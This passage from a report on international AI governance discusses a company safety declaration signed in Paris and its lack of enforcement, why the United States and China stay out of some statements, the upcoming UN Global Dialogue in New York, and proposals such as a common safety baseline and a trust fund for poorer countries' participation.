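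A company's signature on the declaration has some value, because if OpenAI, for example, failed to disclose a known risk, journalists and its own employees could cite the declaration against it. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Two signatories could therefore both honour the text even if one stopped at a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster and the other at 1 in 100. The declaration also gives American officials no new duty to enforce what American companies promised in Paris.

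The United States and China do sign some statements. Both joined 86 countries' call for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI after a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. That text contained no binding commitments, but neither did the Call or the Paris declaration, so fear of legal obligations cannot fully explain why the two countries stayed out of those.

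A likelier reason is concern about what the later texts might lead to. The Call suggests an institution that could verify compliance, and American officials have repeatedly rejected international control of AI. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel, and it may dislike agreements that start among a few mostly Western governments. The Call does, however, ask UN members to build the institution. The two countries' own talks on AI incidents show that they will discuss safety when they control the format.

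States that only bear the risk have their next chance to ask for more when the Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) says the next co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. It also says that the Dialogue's openness gives it legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder, because 163 delegations can easily settle for positions that none of them objects to.

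The statements from Geneva suggest that governments will agree more easily on access to technology than on security. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, found that governments said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace. It identified universal access, together with the ability to govern it, as the one recurring theme that might produce commitments.

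In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister proposed several steps that the UN could take at once, including a common baseline for safety built from existing standards, a formal channel between the UN's scientific panel and the diplomats, and a trust fund so that poorer countries could afford to take part. The fund, modelled on one that pays for participation in the UN's climate panel, would help Malawi send a representative to New York to ask for a warning, but would not give it a right to receive one.
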